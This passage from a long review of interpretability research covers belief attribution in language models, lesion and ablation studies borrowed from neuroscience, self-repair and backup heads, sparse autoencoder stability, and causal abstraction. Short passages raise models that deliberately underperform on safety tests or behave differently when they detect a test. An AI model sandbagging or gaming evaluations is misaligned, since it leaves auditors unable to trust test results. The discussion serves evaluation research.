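They cite a study by Geng and colleagues (2025) as an example. The researchers asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or simply read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had shifted significantly and their choices had shifted too. Anyone deploying a model for long conversations can use this result without deciding whether the model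 believes anything.

Friedman and Duede want such tests to be severe, meaning that a model without the property being tested would almost certainly fail. They then describe a severe test as one where failing shows that the model almost certainly lacks the property. This is a different requirement, because it means that the test must rarely fail a model that has the property. Safety tests need to meet both requirements, but a model that deliberately underperforms would fail despite having the ability, so the test would not meet the second.

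### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) is the most direct test of whether the concept of belief helps to predict what language models do. The paper tests whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts.

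| Type of prompt | Number | Version for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | Give a probability, choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
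| Cost of errors | 4 | Missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three types match. Someone who gives the disease a probability *p* and bets that it is present, winning *r* points if right and losing 1 if wrong, expects to gain *pr* − (1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1), so a bet that wins 4 points is worth taking above 20%. Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.

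For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability of a "yes" to prompt *j* depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> logit(*z*)

The logit of *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose β is 2 and α is 2.77. The model would then answer "yes" 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.2 and 88% when it is 0.4, so its threshold for this prompt is 0.2.

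The formula's simplicity guards against the lectern problem, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tested their predictions on answers they had held back. They inferred *z* from a model's three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The paper's introduction summarises the results more favourably, with scores above 90%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case or a more flexible formula made almost no difference. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers tested them on a type of decision, a subject area, or both that they had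 left out when fitting the formula.

A stated probability was a good measure of the hidden number. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Stated probabilities were a worse measure for weaker models, which also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

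These results weaken Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that models' behaviour may be too unstable for beliefs and desires to explain it. They also bear on the difference between belief and acceptance, although Smolin and Wilder did not design the study for that purpose. The bets and error costs changed the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, and the strongest model's thresholds moved roughly as the payoffs required. A system with a stable degree of belief would behave this way. But the stakes were imaginary, and a model might treat a claim differently when its choice had real consequences.

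Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering. A capable model may have written out a fresh estimate each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. The answers would then agree because the estimates were consistent, and the model might have no standing belief about the patient between prompts.

In another of the study's experiments, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of what looks like a model's belief is therefore specific to one conversation, and an auditor could get a different result in another.

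### What behaviour leaves open

Systems that behave alike can work differently inside. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of barn owls and gerbils, which both judge how far to the left or right a sound is but use different algorithms and circuits to do it. An interpretationist can accept this, because on that view two systems with the same pattern of behaviour have the same beliefs, however they produce the behaviour. The internal differences are a more serious problem for an auditor, since two models that have agreed on every test so far may behave differently on the next one.

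A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge this and call for behavioural studies that account for strategic behaviour, but don't say how to design them. Coherent answers don't rule out such behaviour, because a model that recognised Smolin and Wilder's prompts as a test could give 16 perfectly coherent answers and act on a different estimate elsewhere. An interpretationist would say that the model's behaviour outside tests is part of the pattern that determines its beliefs. That may be right as an account of belief, but it doesn't help someone who can only observe the model during tests.

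Even an honest model may surprise people in untested conditions. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the slow, piecemeal progress this implies as appropriate caution. Smolin and Wilder's predictions did carry over to new subjects, but every task was of the same kind, a single yes-or-no decision about a described case. Knowing a mechanism can justify extrapolating further, as it did in predicting that other misleading labels would fool the image model CLIP.

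### Why many mechanists reject the choice

Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers have to identify and describe a behaviour before they can explain it. Ablation, patching and steering already measure how internal changes affect behaviour. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should also use behavioural experiments to narrow down the possible mechanisms. These experiments would look at how a model fails, what it does in unusual cases, and whether its errors are typical of a particular algorithm.

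Dennett's account leads to a similar division of labour. On his view, an internal state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that we can already predict by taking the intentional stance. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to establish that a belief exists, then look for the state that carries it. Smolin and Wilder likewise see their method as a way to specify precisely what behaviour a mechanism must explain.

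Such a search could start from their hidden number. On a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek V3.2, researchers could train a probe to predict *z* from the activations produced by a patient's description, then shift the activations along the direction the probe found. If the reported probabilities, bets and screening decisions all moved by the amounts the fitted formulas predict, the model would have an internal state that functions in many ways like a belief. If only the reported probabilities moved, the probe would have found something that affects the model's reported confidence but not its decisions. If no single direction moved all the answers together, Dennett could still call the model a believer, but a representationalist would have reason to doubt it.

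## The case against using brain science as a guide to neural networks

Interpretability researchers have borrowed lesions, stimulation and decoding from neuroscience. Sceptics doubt that these methods explain even the brain, and neuroscientists usually can't check, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

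### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Its 3,510 transistors fetch, decode and carry out instructions from memory. The researchers could simulate the chip exactly because another team had photographed it under a microscope and traced every connection. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. Each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up, with nobody playing.

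The lesion study in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time and tested whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor does something very simple, such as helping to add two digits, and matters to Donkey Kong only because that game happens to need it while starting up.

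The tuning study compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as some neurons in the visual cortex do. None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

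The connectivity results were mixed. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, and some of these types matched real roles, such as storing information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

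These results were misleading partly because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They also had no hypothesis to test about the chip's parts, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

The same problem can arise in language models. A model uses the same weights to write a poem or check a tax return, depending on the prompt, just as the chip runs whatever program is in memory. An attention head needed for one task may therefore be no more specialised for it than the supposed Donkey Kong transistors were for their game. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem in GPT-2 small by using sentences that all required the same kind of choice between two names. The chip study is therefore a strong argument against applying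 standard analyses to whatever behaviour is convenient, but a weaker one against experiments that isolate an operation and test a specific account of it.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

Lesions can also mislead because the rest of the system reacts to them. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do this reliably, which would normally be good evidence that the task depends on the motor cortex. But according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, one injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers decided to destroy the area permanently. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly,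 without having practised.

The zebra finches whose singing recovered after permanent damage show why this can happen. The damaged region, Nif, sends signals to HVC, which generates the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost most of Nif, HVC's resting activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing also returned. HVC could evidently generate the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input.

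Behaviour can recover without the original neural activity fully returning. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers blocked inhibitory neurons in the HVC of songbirds over a long period. The birds' songs recovered even though their neural activity returned only partly to normal.

Another complication is that two regions may be able to do the same job. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger eye movements. Permanently losing either area causes only brief difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. Removing one area at a time would therefore make both look unimportant.

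### Compensation inside a language model

Language models also compensate for damage, and they do it within a single run. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. The direct effect of a head is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

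For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was removed, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda trace part of the effect to a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the division magnifies what the other components contributed. Their rough estimate is that this makes up for about 30% of the lost direct effect.

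They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components contribute. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This can look as if the neuron made up for the missing head, even though it added nothing to the score.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains compensation in general. Instead of only removing a component's signal, they vary its strength, λ. The signal is intact when λ is 1, absent when it is 0 and reversed when it is −1. The contribution of a later component *r* to the answer is then

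*E*<sub>r</sub>(λ) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub>λ

own<sub>r</sub> is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ<sub>r</sub> is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ<sub>r</sub> is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, if own<sub>r</sub> is 0.1 and γ<sub>r</sub> is −0.5, the component contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.1 when the signal is gone and 0.6 when it is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and damaged models might think the component had switched on to replace what was lost.

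In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 components the signal could reach had a reliably non-zero γ<sub>r</sub>, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. When GPT-2 small chose between two names, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

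This is good evidence that much of what looks like a response to damage is already happening in the intact model. It doesn't show that all compensation works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs concern words for truth and falsity. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in GPT-2 small's name task to two heads that normally oppose the predicted name, and finds that the backup heads work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the opposing heads became almost inactive and the backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct links to selected backup heads did not reproduce their response, so that response must depend on more than those links.

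Compensation makes it risky to test components one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backup heads together did 1.9 times the damage of their individual effects added up. As with the two eye-movement areas, removing each part separately underestimates what they do together.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove a chosen set of heads and measure how much more important another head becomes. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measurements of a head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. But researchers still have to choose which heads to remove first, so the method can't by itself guarantee that a circuit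 is complete.

### Whether selective units matter

Neuroscientists have often looked for neurons that respond to a single kind of thing, such as faces. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) instead describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. These mixtures can make information easier to use, though they may look disorderly.

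In Othello-GPT, for example, a weighted sum of ownership (*m*) and whose turn it is (*t*), each coded as 1 or −1, can't give the colour of a disc. But suppose there were also a neuron, *a*, that was 1 when the disc belonged to the current player and it was Black's turn, and 0 otherwise. The colour would then be 4*a* − *m* − *t* − 1, which a linear probe can compute. A researcher who ignored *a* because it represented neither ownership nor turn alone would miss the neuron that let the probe compute the colour.

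Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more in image classifiers. They measured selectivity as

(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

where μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

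These results depend on averaging over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit usually does little to overall accuracy, but shows that it can badly damage performance on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds made the network much worse at recognising scenes where beds matter. This is a strong reply to Morcos and colleagues, because we should expect a bed detector to help mainly with those scenes.

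Researchers can also discourage selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which networks trained this way still learned their tasks, and sometimes performed better. These experiments show that networks don't need selective units, but a network that has them might still rely on them.

Some networks clearly depend on their selective units. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), researchers suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in a model's vision system and found that the model needed them to perceive faces. Stimulating such units biased it towards seeing faces. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M with close counterparts in GPT-2. Removing these neurons, about 7% of those in the feed-forward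 layers, harmed the model's predictions far more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable clue about which units to test, provided that the tests use inputs those units are supposed to help with.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Because researchers have full access to a network, they can search thousands of directions for one that changes the model's answer when they patch it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a direction may play no part in how the model normally produces the answer. This problem is hard even to detect in a brain.

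A tiny hypothetical network should output whatever number it receives. It stores three values, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. When it runs normally, *h*₁ and *h*₃ both equal the input, and *h*₂ is always zero.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with a patch from the other run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

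The patch uses a direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. Copying the second run's position along this direction into the first run adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The output becomes 5, even though only *h*₃ normally carries the input to the output. The patch has used information from *h*₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate *h*₂, which normally carries no information. This could make it look as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input.

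Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would change the output. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2 small's name task and in factual recall. This may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that some good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how they trained and tested their patches. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching in general, and they describe a case where it agrees with an earlier circuit analysis. The toy network alone shows that a predicted change in the answer is weaker evidence when the researcher has searched for a direction that produces it.

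### Complex systems and the cost of finding circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a neural network is a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from so many interactions that a short account of its mechanisms will leave out too much. They also cite disappointing results, such as a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers found attention heads that help to select the right letter, but their account of these heads was only partly right when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

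Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, known as representation engineering, which studies and controls patterns of activity spread across the whole network. There is a good case for this approach. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a flock, which depends on each bird matching the direction of its neighbours, a rule nobody could discover by studying one bird alone. But the same paper traces representation engineering to a view of the brain from neuroscience. The objection is therefore less to brain science as a whole than to the part of it that starts from neurons and circuits.

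Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation needn't be reductionist, because the parts of a mechanism can be large. Meteorologists can explain a hurricane by its eye and its bands of rain without tracking molecules. This answers the charge that mechanists must start with the smallest parts. But it doesn't show that a large language model has a manageable number of large parts, or that researchers can find them with reasonable effort.

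*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how much computation it takes to find circuits in a neural network. One of the problems it covers is finding the smallest set of neurons that can by itself produce a network's output for a given input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The number of possible sets is large (the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone give about 2 × 10⁴³), but that wouldn't make the problem hard by itself, since computers quickly sort lists that have far more possible orders.

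Many related problems are also hard, and some remain hard even when researchers accept an approximate answer or limit features such as the size of the circuit. Finding a circuit that works for every input is harder still, because checking a proposed circuit may require considering every input.

The proofs concern the worst case, and only for networks made entirely of feed-forward layers, not transformers. Trained networks may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find. The proofs also don't show that any published circuit is wrong, but they give researchers a reason to doubt that a quick search has found the smallest one.

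Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some more modest problems are easy. Suppose a researcher lists GPT-2 small's 144 heads in any order and keeps only the first *k*. The model gives the right answer with all 144 and fails with none, so at some point removing one more head must make it fail. The researcher can find such a point in at most eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. The heads that remain just before the failure are enough for that answer, and at least one of them is indispensable, although many of the others may not be.

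### How brains and networks differ

The comparison with brains is more useful for some inferences than for others.

| Feature of a network | Inference it helps | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | That a part works through a particular route, because researchers can hold everything else fixed | That an effect is part of normal processing, if the intervention creates a state that no input would produce |
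| Exact repetition | That the intervention caused a change in the output | That a result is general because it recurs every time on the same prompt |
| Copying | How one model would behave in many situations from the same starting state | That other models work the same way, because a thousand copies are still one subject |
| No body | That no unrecorded movement or sensation explains the activity | That a state resembling hunger or pain serves a bodily need |
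| Frozen weights | That earlier tests have not changed the model | That the model can do without a part, based on its recovery after damage |
| Many characters | That a state belongs to a character, if it changes only when the character does | That a belief or goal found inside is the model's own |

Frozen weights matter most for ablation. Otchy and colleagues discovered that silencing a brain region had misled them when their rats and finches later performed the same behaviour without it. A damaged network with frozen weights never recovers, so ablation shows only the immediate effect. Researchers could retrain the network, but it might learn a new solution, whereas the finches recovered without practising.

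Because researchers have full access to a neural network, they can remove a head and hold the later components at the values they had in the intact model. This separates the effect of losing the head from the later components' reactions to the loss, and neuroscientists have no equivalent, since they cannot hold the rest of an animal's brain exactly as it was before a lesion. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads they had identified at their original values, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name fell sharply, which confirmed that these heads had been compensating.

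Because a neural network has no body, it is harder to say what its states are for. A chatbot can write convincingly about hunger without having anything it needs to keep within limits. If researchers find a state in the network that resembles hunger, they can't assume it does what hunger does in an animal.

Neuroscientists can usually assume that one person's beliefs and goals guide a brain's actions over time, even though people can also imagine what someone else believes. Auditors can't assume the same of a neural network, because one network can play many characters. A model writing letters from a con artist to a victim, for example, may need to represent the con artist's plan, the victim's false belief and the actual facts. An auditor who found the plan inside the model would not yet know whether the model itself had that plan. The auditor could change the character while keeping the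 facts the same to see which states belong to the role, but a state that stayed the same might still belong to another role the model was playing throughout.

### Checking the methods on known networks

Jonas and Kording proposed using systems with a known design to find out which methods work, which is easier to do with neural networks than with brains. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know the program, they can check whether a method recovers the program's steps.

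Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method might work on them and still fail on a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow this gap with InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to follow known circuits. But the training also discourages anything outside the circuit from affecting the output. The networks are therefore a poor test of whether a method can handle backup heads, one of the main reasons ablations give misleading results in real language models.

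## Whether a network has one correct set of parts

Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions. Williams and colleagues find the same assumption in a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, who describe much of interpretability as a search for "the true, disentangled features". This realist view holds that a network has one correct set of parts, and that researchers who arrive at different parts need a better method. Williams and colleagues prefer the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's explanatory pluralism, which holds that science often needs several models that divide the same system in different ways, each suited to a different aim. Someone who wants to control a model's output might then need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception, and neither set would be the single correct one.

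Explanations at different levels of mechanism are compatible, because the smaller parts make up the larger ones, so realists and pluralists can accept them all. The two sides disagree about divisions of a network that cut across each other at the same scale.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a dictionary of directions. The researcher chooses how many items the dictionary has, and this affects which items appear. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found an item that was active on base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, three items replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

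Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries contain what they call canonical units, a set that is unique and complete and whose members can't be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one reconstructed the activations. An item that improved reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

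They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A realist can easily explain these items, since a smaller dictionary may not have room for them.

Other dictionary items are more awkward for realists, because the training objective may create them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items describes a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine items can have one for each combination, so it describes the blue square with a single active item. Training penalises active items, so it favours the nine combinations even though the network represents only six properties.

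Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the large dictionaries. It broke down an item for Albert Einstein into components including scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an item's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many items may be more than combinations of simpler ones. The researchers also had to choose the second autoencoder's size, so its components may be divisible too.

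Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, but doubt that larger dictionaries will find them. One reason may be that some concepts aren't single directions. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. There is no correct number of directions for describing a circle.

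### Dictionaries from different runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same data from one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 items, and only the random starting weights differed. An item counted as reappearing in another run if that run had an item pointing within about 46 degrees of it. That is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

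About 52% of items were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. With much more training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and levelled off.

The unstable items matter less to the reconstruction. Removing a set of stable items did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable items are also active less than half as often as stable ones, and they tend to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. But they aren't just noise, because together the unstable items from one run lie mostly in a limited region of activation space, called a subspace, and nearly the same subspace recurs in other runs.

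Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this could happen. They generated the data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the items for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane, so different runs can find different pairs and perform about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable item in GPT-2 arises this way.

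They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable items fell sharply, although automatic methods still produced descriptions that scored well. The drop gives the realist good evidence that the stable items reflect something the trained network learned. But agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older design left only 0.3% of items unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the main design.

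Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that autoencoders will find the same items either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data. Those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their items closely matched its own. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the items will eventually converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions share one set of items, which is what a realist needs to establish.

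### Every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list the possible explanations and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. They counted explanations as conflicting only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, so a pluralist can't reconcile them by pointing to different aims.

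They tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, trying to interpret every neuron as a logic gate such as AND or NOR. This meant choosing a threshold above which a neuron's activation counted as 1. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

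They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tried two algorithms, and both perfectly matched different parts of the network, with 159 matches in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates reduced it no further. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

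These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only in what the output neuron would do if both gates feeding into it were 0, which never happens when the network runs normally. Others differ in whether a first-layer neuron detects "neither input is on" or "the inputs are not both on". Both interpretations work because the neuron's activation falls into three ranges, for zero, one or two active inputs, and the threshold can go in either gap between them. A realist can reply that the neuron tracks how many inputs are on, and that the conflict comes from insisting on describing it as a logic gate.

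The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, but each shows only that a part of the network can compute XOR by itself. The full network may not rely on that part alone. A network with redundant parts, such as GPT-2 small's backup heads, can contain many such circuits. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against the usual tests, but a weaker one against the idea that a network has one correct description, since that description might need to include the redundancy.

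Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. They could prefer the simplest circuit, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation because it uses one extra neuron. Stricter tests might help, such as requiring a causal reason for every part an explanation leaves out. It may also be impossible to tell from the evidence which explanation is correct. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

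Large language models might not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why it would disappear.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The stricter tests would draw on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and use it to describe ablation, patching, steering and sparse autoencoders in one mathematical language.

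An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the network first computes *s* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The researcher then proposes a mapping that specifies which activations hold *s* and which hold *z*, and tests it with a kind of activation patching called an interchange intervention.

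Suppose the network adds 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 5, 8 and 4 in another. In the algorithm, *s* is 3 in the first run and 13 in the second. Putting the second value into the first run changes the answer from 6 to 13 + 3 = 16. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold *s* from the second run into the first. If the network also answers 16, its behavior matches the algorithm's. Other hypotheses about those activations predict different answers.

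| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 5 + 8 + 3 = 16 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + 8 + 4 = 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 5 + 8 + 4 = 17 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses like those in the table at each layer of a GPT-2 small model trained on this task.

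The network can hold *s* in combinations of neurons as well as in whole neurons. In a later version of the method, distributed alignment search, researchers rotate the activation space, swap some of the coordinates in the rotated space, and rotate back. They train the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. To find out, researchers need to divide the network's variables into separate blocks and match each block to at most one variable in the algorithm. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the same network and algorithm can have more than one such matching, so even perfect agreement doesn't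 guarantee a unique set of parts.

### When the mapping does the work

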